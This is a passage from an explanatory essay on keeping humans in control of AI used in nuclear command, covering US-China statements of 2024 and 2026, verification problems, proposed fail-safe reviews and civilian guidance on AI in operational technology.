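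On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Scharre and Depp called China's statement a valuable first step. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the affirmation an agreement, though both countries had at least stated the same intention.

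The 2022 American promise is broader than the 2024 statement, which mentions only the final decision. The word "informing" in the 2022 promise could also cover warning and intelligence.

President Trump was less interested in limits. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would begin a regular dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a channel for notifying each other. This could help if one country's system malfunctioned during a crisis, provided someone with authority answered.

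Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented than the 2024 statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

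Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. The two governments have also not defined a "major" action or said how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

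Checking such a promise would be much harder than counting missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. No similar instrument can show whether a president's advisers wrote a warning report themselves or copied it from an AI model.

In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also stated a policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The statement mentions the working of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities and the need for human action to carry out a launch decision. The passage Hays quotes does not mention the accuracy of warning data.

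In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, they are meant to preserve human accountability and protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November. Protecting skills could reduce undue deference to AI, because an officer who has never judged raw sensor data has little basis for rejecting a model's answer.

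All these promises concern who decides, and none of them secures the information that person receives. In 1979, humans controlled every American nuclear weapon when a training tape falsely showed them a Soviet attack. If the president had ordered a launch because of that tape, it would still have been consistent with the United States' later promise of human control.

### Reviewing the whole system

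The Nuclear Threat Initiative's main proposal, which addresses this gap more directly, is for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how a nuclear system could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams argues that these reviews now need to cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she thinks both assumptions may no longer hold.

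A useful review would trace each piece of information that reaches the president back to its source and note every model that altered or summarised it. Reviewers could then switch off or corrupt each model in an exercise and see whether anyone noticed. This would test the sensor-vote problem on a real command system, including any intelligence software that officials do not count as part of NC3.

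Secrecy would limit what the public learned. People who knew the earlier Red Domino review of the land-based missiles still disagree about whether it found serious weaknesses. AI also changes faster than the equipment such reviews usually cover. If a review takes a year and engineers update a model every three months, the report may describe a model four versions old. Governments would have to repeat at least part of the testing after every major update.

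### Guidance for grids and reactors

Civilian agencies have given more specific advice. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and several foreign partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical systems such as power grids and water plants. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks specific to AI, consider whether they need it, test it before use, plan for its failure, and keep humans responsible for safety. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

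The agencies favour designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting connection back in. For example, a power company could use a model to predict which transformer will fail and leave an engineer to decide what to do. The existing protective relays would keep working even if the prediction was wrong.

Much of this advice would suit nuclear command. A warning center can send copies of its data outward, keep the original readings on a separate display, and practise working with the AI switched off. This practice would help officers keep a fallback, like the manual switches Ukraine's power companies used in 2015.

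Other lessons transfer poorly to nuclear command. A grid operator sees equipment fail every week and can compare a model's predictions with what happened. Nuclear commanders cannot make that comparison for the case that matters most, the attack they are preparing for, because they have never seen one.

If a model and a hard-wired trip disagree at a reactor, operators can shut the plant down, usually losing only some electricity generation. Commanders who receive conflicting warnings have no equally safe option. They may lose weapons and communications if they wait during a real attack, or start a war if they launch in response to a false warning. Waiting is the better choice if enough of the force can survive to retaliate later, as submarines at sea are meant to do. A country with such a force does not have to act on warnings it distrusts, and it has less need for an AI that speeds up the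 decision.
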